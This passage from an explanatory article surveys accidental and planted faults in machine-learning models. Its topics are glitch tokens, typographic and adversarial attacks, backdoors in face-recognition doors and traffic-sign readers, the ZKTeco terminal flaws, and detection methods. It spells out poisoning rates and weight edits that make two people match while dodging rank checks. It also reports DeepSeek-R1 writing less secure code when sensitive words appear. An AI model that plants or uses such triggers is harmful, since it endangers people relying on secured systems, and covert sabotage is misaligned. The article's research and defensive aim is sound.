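where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, e shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Either way, the rest of the network receives a list of numbers that it never learned to use.

Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the GPT-3 vocabulary with requests to repeat a string, and narrowed the failures down to 374. Of these, 241 were word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT gave back as "website". The other 133 caused the stranger behaviour. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), reports that GPT-J, which has the same tokenizer, repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens but all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. Looking strange therefore does not by itself make a string fail. The tokenizer cuts a nonsense string into familiar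 pieces, but keeps the username "SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single unfamiliar one.

Land and Bartolo worked out how to find these tokens from the weights alone. In many models, an input embedding with a length close to zero is enough to raise suspicion. Others use one table both for reading tokens and for scoring the next token, and there the sign is a direction. Each training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer, so tokens that are never right all drift the same way. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and compute for every token i

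distance(i) = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (|eᵢ| |u|)

A small distance makes a token suspect. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and count a token as confirmed bad if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that the indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared. Testing the whole vocabulary found 191 bad tokens, and testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175.

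| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 |

Bad tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The problem is worse when the vocabulary is large or when the tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, has three times as many bad tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is SolidGoldMagikarp, which GPT-2 handles. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the same collection of text they used to train the model, and only ten bad tokens were found.

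Embedding length is an imperfect guide to which tokens a model saw in training. An early version of OLMo had no weight decay, so its unused embeddings never shrank. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) used the weights of OpenAI's open model to argue that GPT-5's training data included phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length.

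Current models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4, by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. The criterion for failure is much looser here, so these figures don't mean that the fault has spread since 2024. Counting characters is hard for language models in general, and 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only that test. The errors can still matter in practice. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but when the name was written as "fortawesome" it described a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of the failing tokens without changing the weights, by swapping each one for other tokens that spell the same text.

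### Writing that overrides the picture

A rarely trained token fails because training barely updated its weights, whereas a shortcut forms when training strengthens the wrong weights because relying on them works well on the training data.

The best-known case concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of several possible captions and picks the closest. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, which it identified with 86% confidence. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with more than 99% confidence.

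Writing that appears in captioned web pictures usually matches the subject. If a photo shows a shop with "bakery" over its door, the caption probably mentions a bakery. Reading the sign is therefore an easy way for a model to lower its loss, and doing so raises the loss on hardly any training pictures. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the two kinds of evidence feed into the same part of the network. The paper label is as convenient for an attacker as a planted trigger, because it works on many objects and anyone can write one.

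Many later vision-language models used CLIP's image encoder or a similar one. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that misleading text also fooled well-known commercial and open-source models of that generation. Those models are now old, so the results don't measure how strong the effect is in the models of late 2026. Developers can't fix the problem by simply training models to ignore text, because people want them to read receipts, forms and road signs. Models have to learn when writing describes the thing it is attached to, which is harder than learning to read or to ignore text.

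### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example can cause a failure without an odd word or a visible label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. They argued that these small changes add up across the pixels to a large change in the classifier's output.

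Suppose the office door computes its score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding the results. If the attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ, then

new score = old score + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n

Suppose the photograph has 150 × 150 = 22,500 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. The door opens when the score is above zero, and a stranger scores −3.5. The attacker makes each pixel 2 levels brighter if its weight is positive and 2 levels darker if it is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.0002, but together they raise it by 22,500 × 0.0002 = 4.5. The stranger now scores 1, and the door opens.

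Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If each pixel went up or down by 2 levels on the toss of a coin, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by √22,500 × 0.0002 = 0.03. Testing the door with noisy photographs therefore would not reveal that the attack is possible. The attack is also weaker at lower resolution. With the same weights, an attacker could add only 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 to the score of a 100-pixel image.

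For small changes to its input, a real network behaves roughly like one big sum. To find out which way to push each pixel, the attacker can use the same calculation as training, but keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight. This is easiest for someone who can read the weights, although attackers can also estimate these rates of change by sending the network many slightly different images.

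In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that trained networks give weight to patterns people cannot see because many of those patterns are useful. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, for example a dog as a cat, then relabelled the images with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. It had learned something about real cats from the altered pictures of dogs. If the proposal is right, an adversarial example exploits a feature that helps the model most of the time.

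### Inputs unlike the training data

Some failures occur without an attacker or a misleading feature. A classifier returns an answer for any input, and its confidence can rise when it should fall.

Suppose a door's recognition system gives each employee a score, and a visitor scores 2 for Dana and 1 for another employee. The usual way to turn two scores a and b into a probability for the first is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which here gives Dana 73%. Low winter sun then makes every pixel three times as bright, and the camera does not adjust. If the scores are plain weighted sums of pixel brightness, they become 6 and 3, and Dana's probability rises to 95%, even though the light adds no information about who the visitor is. Training did not correct this because none of the training photographs were that bright.

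The language model Claude Opus 5 may have the same kind of failure. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) sent it only the words "see the below" followed by a dash, and received long, unrelated replies. The replies looked like other users' prompts, and Hruss at first thought they had leaked. The later explanation was that the model had treated the message as an unfinished document and continued it.

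The blog Austin's Nerdy Things (2026) tested whether a hidden template on the server could explain this. Its author sent the opening lines of a blog file, ending with the words "layout: post". One reply began with "_id:", which turns the last word into "post_id:", a plausible next entry in such a file. A fixed template could not have produced a reply that depended on the last word typed.

The replies to "see the below" in Hruss's report are better explained by the message being unfinished than by a glitch token. Tang and colleagues cite the report as an example of a glitch token, but the phrase consists of everyday words. Post-training probably includes few messages that stop halfway, so the model may return to continuing the text, as it did before it became an assistant. This is harmless in a chat, but an agent could do real damage if it received a truncated file and invented the missing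 part.

### Whether anyone can tell a planted trigger from an accidental one

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct label, "cat". The resulting classifier tended to label other things as cats when they wore hats. They also found that, with unaltered training data, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which adding antlers to other animals made a classifier label them as deer. Only the hats are a backdoor by the usual definition, but in the data both hats and antlers are features that go with a particular label.

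These examples don't prove the general claim, but a short argument proves a version of it. Suppose an intruder's accomplice takes 50 photographs of various people in green sunglasses and relabels them "Dana". Suppose instead that the company handed out green sunglasses at a summer party, and a software bug labeled the same 50 photographs "Dana". The training sets are identical, so training with the same settings produces identical weights. A detector computes its result from the data and the weights, so it must give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Only outside evidence, such as a record of who changed the labels, can distinguish the two cases.

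Defences against poisoned data therefore rest on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues set out what goes wrong with the common ones.

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different from clean ones in the network's internal activity | An attacker who knows the defence can make them blend in |
| The trigger is small or faint | An ordinary object, such as a hat, can serve as a trigger |
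| Poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones | The attacker can poison examples without giving them wrong labels |
| The features an honest model needs are more common than the poison | Many useful features are rare in real data |

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the labelled answer on images with some feature, when k other images with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is then

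s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of a dataset of tiny images. They tried eight attacks, after which the poisoned models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. When they removed the most suspicious 10% of the training examples (20% in one case) and trained again, the figure rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by two or three percentage points.

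This assumption can fail. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the networks learned the trigger so thoroughly that one more example made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero until the researchers trained on smaller subsets. The method also measures only strength. A handful of legitimate photographs of a rare dog breed could have a strong effect too, and a filter that discards strong features would remove them.

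Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 triggers that nobody had planted, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class. A poisoned model used for comparison needed a patch five times as large. In a model that judges whether a film review is favourable, inserting the word "tomatoes" reversed the model's judgement of 90% of the test reviews.

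Their definition of a backdoor does not require intent. It requires high accuracy on clean inputs, a trigger that usually works, and a changed input that a human observer would still classify correctly. The last requirement rules out cases such as covering the picture with a large photograph of a dog, where "dog" is a reasonable answer. But researchers have to replace the human observer with a numerical limit, such as the size of the patch, and the count depends on that limit. The figure of 315 therefore shows that accidental triggers are common, but it isn't a natural rate. Tao and colleagues also needed access to the weights to calculate their triggers. A person is unlikely to produce the right 22 × 22 patch by chance, although a reviewer could easily write "tomatoes".

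Imperfect assumptions can still be useful. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate injected backdoors from natural features by checking whether the trigger consists of the same features that normally distinguish the two classes, as antlers distinguish deer from horses. If it does, the method treats the trigger as natural. If it doesn't, as with a yellow square that turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign, the method treats the trigger as injected. This should work against a careless attacker, but one who chooses hats or antlers as the trigger could evade detection.

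Anyone may discover and exploit a natural adversarial example, but a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe works only with its secret key. The change to the input that triggers the backdoor can also be much smaller. For an input of d numbers, they estimate the size of a natural adversarial change at around √d and theirs at around d^ε, where ε is a small constant. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 compared with 4. This difference is little help to an investigator, because without the key there is no practical way to find the small change.

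### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike, a security firm, wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model graded the security of the code and agreed with a human grader on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's website or app could have affected the results.

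With no description of the customer, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline and amounts to about 8 more vulnerable answers per 100. CrowdStrike says mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no separate rates for them.

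The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each description received 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers, against about 48 at the baseline. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points. An 8-point gap would then arise by chance in roughly one comparison in 35, or three or four times in a study with 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike also gives no rate for an industrial control system without the mention of Tibet, so the type of customer may explain part of the rise. The stronger evidence is that several sensitive terms shifted the rate in the same direction, and that a smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed a larger effect.

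If the effect is real, sabotage is one possible explanation, though CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's view, since planted triggers in published experiments often work more than 90% of the time, while this one would make an extra 8 answers in 100 insecure. But the small effect doesn't rule out sabotage, because a saboteur might prefer one to avoid suspicion.

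CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to treat Falun Gong as a bad subject might have taught it to associate the name with bad behaviour in general, including careless programming. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave elsewhere. A more mundane possibility is that any unusual and irrelevant detail lowers the quality of the code. To test that, someone would have to compare the sensitive words with equally rare but politically neutral ones. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the political training, if DeepSeek kept them, would show when the effect appeared, though neither test would show what anyone at the company had intended.

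R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, and this looks more deliberate than the drop in quality. In some cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help. The refusals must come from the weights, since there was no outside filter. A company that has to follow content rules has an obvious reason to train the model to refuse. The same phrase may therefore trigger two faults, an intended refusal and an accidental drop in quality, and a customer who sees only the outputs could not tell which was intended.

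### What intent changes

Whether a fault was planted affects who is to blame and what else an investigator should look for. If an accomplice mislabelled the photographs, the company has a culprit to find, and everything that person had write access to is suspect. Someone who planted one trigger could have planted others, and would have chosen ones that the usual tests miss. Accidental faults also come in groups, but those in a group share a cause, so an engineer who discovers that one Reddit username breaks a model can try the other names on the same leaderboard. A model that nobody sabotaged may still have other triggers, as the 56 normally trained models show.

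The repair depends on where the fault is, whether or not someone planted it. An unused token may need a new embedding or a different tokenization, while a model that relies on a shortcut needs training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Tao and colleagues found accidental triggers and removed them by retraining the models with those triggers, which lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

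The toy scorer from the account of poisoning shows why a planted trigger needs the same treatment. With w = 5, a stranger in green sunglasses scores 1 and gets in. If the training program is given one photograph of such a stranger, correctly labelled "keep shut", the slope for w is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a step size of 1 lowers w to 4.27. A second photograph lowers it to 3.70, the stranger's score drops to −0.30, and the door stays shut. The calculation uses the current value of w, regardless of how training produced it. However, if the 50 mislabelled photographs stay in the training set, the next model trained on it will probably learn the same rule again, whether an accomplice or a software bug put Dana's name on them.

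## Face-recognition doors and other models that guard physical things

The office door in the green-sunglasses example used one network to score every employee, but real systems usually divide the work among several models. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether a backdoor in just one of those models could let the wrong person through.

### From the camera to the lock

The camera sends its picture to a face detector, a network that draws a box around each face and marks five landmarks on it. An ordinary program then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. A detector trained mostly on well-lit faces may miss someone in a dark lobby, so the door stays shut. A backdoored detector can report a face where there is only a printed pattern, or misplace the landmarks so that the later models receive a crooked face.

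The next step is a liveness check, which decides whether the camera is facing a living person or a photograph or screen. Face recognition needs this check because it is designed to tolerate changes in pose, expression and lighting. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* points out that this tolerance also helps an intruder who holds up a printed photo.

 

A backdoor in the liveness check makes a photograph with the trigger pass as a living face. Few researchers have studied such backdoors, according to the same paper (2025). A gap in the training data, such as an unfamiliar type of screen, could have a similar effect without any attacker.

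The extractor then turns the aligned face into an embedding, which in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues built is a list of 512 numbers. A backdoor here moves the embedding of anyone with the trigger. An edge-case failure, such as one caused by low winter sun, moves it by accident. Finally, the matcher compares the new embedding e with every enrolled embedding eᵢ, for example by computing

similarity(i) = (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

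If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the controller releases the lock. The matcher has no learned weights, so it cannot contain a learned backdoor. However, anyone who can lower the threshold or add a face to the database can open the door without a backdoor.

### What a false-match rate covers

Suppose the supplier states a false-match rate of one in a million. This means that if the system compares photographs of two different people, it wrongly accepts them as the same person once in a million comparisons on average. The door compares each stranger with all 2,000 enrolled people, so the chance of at least one false match is

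1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000 ≈ 0.002

or 0.2% per attempt. If the stranger had to present a badge and the door compared the face only with the badge's owner, the chance would be one in a million. A trigger that works 90% of the time gives any wearer a 90% chance, 450 times the figure for an ordinary stranger.

The 0.2% is calculated as if false matches were spread evenly, but the average can be low even when one face matches far too many people. Suppose one face in 10,000 has a 1% chance of matching each enrolled person, and no other face causes false matches. The average is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the door meets its specification. Yet if the 2,000 comparisons are independent, someone with that face is almost certain to get in.

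A master face is an input that matches many people, and a master print is the fingerprint equivalent. Small fingerprint sensors read only part of a finger and often store several partial prints per user, which gives an artificial print with common ridge patterns many chances to match. This doesn't require tampering with the model. Le Roux and colleagues cite earlier research that found master faces ineffective against clean models, so they may pose little risk to a well-trained system.

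The false-match rate, like clean accuracy, can't reveal a planted trigger that is missing from the test. If nobody in the test wears the green sunglasses, the result is the same whether the sunglasses open the door for every stranger or for none. A larger test without the sunglasses doesn't help. Three million independent comparisons without a false match would give 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a million, but only for people like those in the test, and an intruder can choose to wear the sunglasses.

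Le Roux and colleagues found that, on a standard set of test photographs, their backdoored extractors had about the same balance of false matches and false rejections as clean ones. When the trigger was present, some of the backdoored extractors matched every pair of different people.

### Accessories on real faces

Chen and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Adding 57 images with pasted-on glasses was enough for the attack to succeed around 90% of the time. They then photographed five friends from five angles, first in real sunglasses and then in real reading glasses. To test each person, they poisoned the training data with photographs of the other four, plus some edited images.

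The results varied from person to person. With the sunglasses, two of the five wearers were always misidentified as the target after 40 poisoned images, while the other three were sometimes not, even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though after 80 poisoned images every wearer was misidentified as the target from at least one angle. *Trembling triggers* (2020) explains that such variation matters because the practical risk depends on how much a trigger can change and still work. Earlier studies had mostly tested face-recognition backdoors with triggers identical to those in the training data.

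*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* tested more objects. The researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects. In one type of network, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses or coloured dot stickers, 99% with either of two face tattoos, 98% with white tape or a bandana, and 69% with earrings. Digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised their success rate to 99%, and moving the sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%.

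The training data in these tests combined about 430 clean photographs with roughly 140 poisoned ones. The poisoned share, a quarter of the total, seems far larger than Chen and colleagues needed, but the dataset was small. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* also reports that an attacker can save effort by pasting sunglasses onto the training photographs and wearing a real pair at the camera.

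### Why a stranger may need an accomplice

The networks in those experiments could only choose among people in their training data, but a company can't retrain its door's network every time it hires someone. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems in practical use are commonly open-set, meaning they can compare people who were not in the training data.

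This makes the attack harder, because the attacker cannot label poisoned photographs "Dana" if Dana isn't in the training data. The attacker can instead train the extractor to give every face with the trigger a similar embedding. If Dana is an accomplice and enrols wearing the green sunglasses, anyone else who wears them will match Dana's record. Without such an enrolment, a stranger in the sunglasses matches nobody on file and the door stays shut. Le Roux and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor with poisoned training data alone, whereas the method of Voth and colleagues also required control of the training loss.

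Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors into 20 systems, and put a backdoor in one model at a time. They measured how often an attack got through the whole system:

survival rate = share detected × share passed as live × share matched

The last term is the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the system accepted as the same person. These are some of the results for one of the 20 systems.

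| Backdoored model | Trigger | Detected | Passed as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Wave pattern over the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, reports a false face | Wave pattern in a square | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
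| Extractor | Wave pattern over the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

The small patch almost always fooled the extractor, but the unmodified liveness check rejected about four in five faces with it. A success rate measured on one model can therefore greatly overstate an attacker's chance of getting through the door.

The most successful attack in the table was on the detector, which does not identify anyone. Its backdoor rotated the landmarks by 30 degrees, so the later models received crooked faces unlike those in their training data. The liveness check passed most of them, and the extractor gave them such similar embeddings that different people matched. The attack relied on the detector's backdoor and on faults in the other two models that nobody had planted, so an engineer who examined only the extractor would find no backdoor.

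These percentages would probably be lower at a real door. Some triggers the models failed to learn still produced matches for 2% to 4% of pairs, which suggests a threshold much looser than one in a million. Le Roux and colleagues also used simple liveness checks because the best industrial methods and datasets are private.

The loose threshold also complicates their result for planted master faces, which would match ordinary staff without an accomplice's help. The trigger matched at most 15.2% of the clean faces it was compared with, which Le Roux and colleagues consider a failure. But at a door that compares each visitor with 2,000 people, even a 1% chance per comparison could be enough to find a match. The test would need to be repeated at a realistic threshold to show whether the attack threatens such a door.

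In a physical test, the trigger was a beige sticky note held in the hand. The researchers photographed ten people over two days and compared pairs of different people holding the note. The survival rate was about 70% when both photographs were from the same day, but only about 20% when they were from different days, probably because the lighting had changed. The attack also failed if a hand covered two sides of the note or someone crossed it out with a pen. An accomplice would normally enrol on one day and the intruder arrive on another, so the more relevant figure is 20%, which is still a hundred times the 0.2% rate for an ordinary stranger.

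Printed patterns that made the detector report a false face did better, with a survival rate above 95%. But a guard might well notice someone enrolling with a sheet of patterned paper. Supervised enrolment without accessories would also prevent anyone from enrolling in the green sunglasses.

The backdoor in the extractor worked when only 0.05% of the training images carried the trigger, but not at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the model forgets the trigger if too many training batches lack it. With 1,024 images per batch, there was on average one poisoned image for every two batches at 0.05%, and one for every ten at 0.01%. The researchers recommend limiting the number of training photographs per person, which would make it harder to reach the necessary share under one name.

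### Making two people match

An attacker who can edit the extractor's weights doesn't need an accomplice or a wearable accessory. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, made a face-recognition model confuse two chosen people by changing only its last layer. They needed photographs of those two people, but no other data or further training.

An example with three-number embeddings shows how this works. Let Dana's embedding be (1, 0, 0), the intruder's (0, 1, 0) and a colleague's (0, 0, 1). All three are at right angles, so nobody matches anybody else. Dana and the intruder differ along the direction u = (1, −1, 0)/√2. The attacker removes that direction by replacing every embedding e with

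e′ = e − (e · u) u

Dana and the intruder now both have the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the colleague's is still (0, 0, 1). The door can no longer distinguish Dana from the intruder, but it can still distinguish both from the colleague. The operation is a matrix multiplication, so the attacker can merge it into the last layer's matrix without adding any code. With 512 directions instead of three, losing one has very little effect on how the door recognizes anyone else.

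Real photographs of the same person have slightly different embeddings, and the edit spreads them further apart. Zehavi and colleagues compensated by stretching the embeddings in the direction that the two people now share. After the edit, the model matched photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. In most experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%.

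Removing the direction of a single person's average embedding stops the model from matching photographs of that person to each other, which could lock an employee out or hide a wanted person from an airport camera. When Zehavi and colleagues did this for ten celebrities, the model failed to match two photographs of the same person between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. They could also make several such edits one after another with little interference between them.

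Ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding a merged pair. A test with 10,000 people involves about 50 million pairs of different people. Even if Dana and the intruder were both among them, their pair would add only 0.02 per million to the false-match rate. Someone who can read the weights has a better chance, because they can check the rank of the last layer's matrix (the number of independent directions it can represent), and removing a direction lowers it. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version of the edit that avoids this check by restoring the rank.

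### Finding the accessory

Raj and colleagues tried to work out which accessory triggers a backdoored face-recognition network. For a given target person, their method uses the network's weights to compute a pattern that makes the network classify clean photographs as that person. It then searches 50 accessories for ones that resemble the pattern, pastes them onto photographs and checks which ones have the same effect.

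For 74% of the networks, the method's top five guesses included an accessory of the right type and colour. Brute force, which tries every accessory at many positions and sizes, achieved 56%. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the method's success rate fell to 68% and brute force's fell to 38%. For triggers made of two objects, the method succeeded only 20% of the time and brute force never did. The collection contained the same kinds of accessory that the researchers had used as triggers, so an unusual object would probably be harder to find.

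The method was less reliable at detecting whether a network had a backdoor at all. When set to flag any network that an accessory fooled on more than 80% of photographs, it caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a planted backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged networks would have one. Raj and colleagues suggest that the other flagged networks have accidental triggers, which an intruder could use in the same way.

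This method requires the model's weights. An operator without them could filter the camera's images instead. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses a vote among five vision-language models.

### Software flaws in a real terminal

In June 2024, the security company Kaspersky (2024) announced 24 vulnerabilities in an access terminal made by ZKTeco. The terminal recognises faces but also accepts passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. One flaw let anyone with a specially made QR code bypass the face model and get in.

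The terminal inserted text from the QR code, which normally identifies one user, directly into a database query. An attacker could write text that the database would run as part of the command, so that the query matched every user instead of just one. The terminal then treated the visitor as the last person it had legitimately admitted. This flaw, called SQL injection, is well known in ordinary software.

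A programmer can fix the mistake with a patch that makes the database always treat the QR text as data. Other programmers can read the patch, and it works on every copy of that software. But patching the QR code handler would not affect a trigger in the face model's weights.

A patch still has to reach the devices. When Kaspersky published its findings, it did not know whether patches were available. GCVE (2024), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists the ZKTeco ProFace X and two Smartec-branded models as affected, with a warning that there may be others. An owner might therefore have a vulnerable terminal without the ZKTeco name on it.

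Kaspersky also found that attackers could add their own photographs to the database or replace programs on the terminal. Kaspersky's technical account on Securelist, *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, describes a function that could write files anywhere on the device with the highest privileges. An attacker could presumably use this ordinary software flaw to replace the face model with a backdoored one.

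The researchers also copied the terminal's entire firmware, which was unencrypted, from a memory chip on its circuit board. An owner may therefore be able to read the firmware of a device that looks sealed by opening it. If the chip stores the face model's weights in a usable format, the owner could examine those too.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoored model in a deployed access system. One reason may be that an intruder who can open a door with a QR code, as the ZKTeco flaws allowed, has little need to poison a training set. This reasoning may not apply to a well-funded attacker who wants access for years, because patching the terminal would end the QR code attack but leave a backdoor in the weights.

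### Failing open or failing locked

Every electronic door also needs a rule for what happens when its system fails. A fail-open lock needs power to stay locked, so it releases in a power cut, while a fail-locked one needs power to unlock. Fail-open locks suit escape routes, where trapping people could kill them. A server room can use a fail-locked one, provided that people inside can still leave using a mechanical handle.

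An attacker can exploit both fail-open and fail-locked doors. Kaspersky found that a QR code with too much data made the ZKTeco terminal restart. If the terminal controlled a fail-open lock and stopped holding it shut during the restart, the code would open the door. If the door was fail-locked, the same code could keep staff out for as long as someone kept presenting it.

Neither setting protects against a backdoor, because the system is still working when someone uses the trigger. The matcher outputs a similarity above the threshold, and the controller releases the lock as it would for Dana. The choice matters once someone discovers the trigger and the company has to decide whether to switch off face recognition. If the door stays locked while face recognition is off, a guard has to check people by hand. Checking 1,000 employees who arrive in the same hour, at ten seconds each, takes nearly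 three hours of work, so the company would need three guards or a second way to identify people.

### Road signs and vehicles

A moving vehicle has no safe default as simple as a locked door. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that read traffic signs. The trigger was a heart drawn in fluorescent ink, which is invisible in normal light and appears under an ultraviolet lamp. Gu and colleagues' sticker affected every vehicle with the backdoored model that passed the sign, whereas an attacker with a lamp can choose when to trigger the backdoor, and a person inspecting the sign afterwards would see nothing unusual.

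The backdoors made models overlook a sign, misread it, or detect a stop sign on a blank board. Yuan and colleagues report that the attack worked in physical tests on conventional sign detectors and vision-language models. It assumes that the attacker controls the training, publishes the model for others to download, and can reach the sign beforehand to apply the ink.

With the vision-language models, the attack also changed the answer about what the vehicle should do. If a model missed a stop sign, its answer would be to carry on, and if it detected a false one, its answer would be to stop immediately. A robot that takes instructions from such a model could be misled in the same way. An emergency stop is a reasonable response to many faults in a slow warehouse robot, but an attacker may want a vehicle to stop suddenly on a motorway.

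## Searching a model for a hidden trigger

How a tester can search for a hidden trigger depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only try inputs and observe the outputs. If they have the weights, they can also calculate which inputs have a suspiciously strong effect, or look for signs of tampering in the weights. If they also have a trusted original, they can check what has changed.

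### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose a tester tries the office door with n random photographs, and a share p of all such photographs include the green sunglasses. The chance that at least one test includes them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 photographs includes the sunglasses, a test with 1,000 photographs has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one of them, and the tester needs about 30,000 photographs to raise that chance to 95%. Even when the sunglasses do appear, the tester sees a single wrong answer among many ordinary errors.

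A text trigger can be far rarer, because the attacker can choose a string that nobody would type by accident. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 3.5 × 10²⁵ five-token strings. Testing all of them at a million per second would take more than a trillion years.

Repeating a prompt doesn't help much either. If a prompt has a chance q of producing the malicious response, R independent attempts produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴿ. If q is one in a million, 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing it.

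### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use the model's own replies to vary the prompt. They start with something ordinary, such as "Tell me a joke", and send the reply back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. If f is the model and xᵢ the prompt at step i, then

xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ)

Each step is a new request, so the model has no memory of the earlier ones. Hasan and Hossain call this self-feeding.

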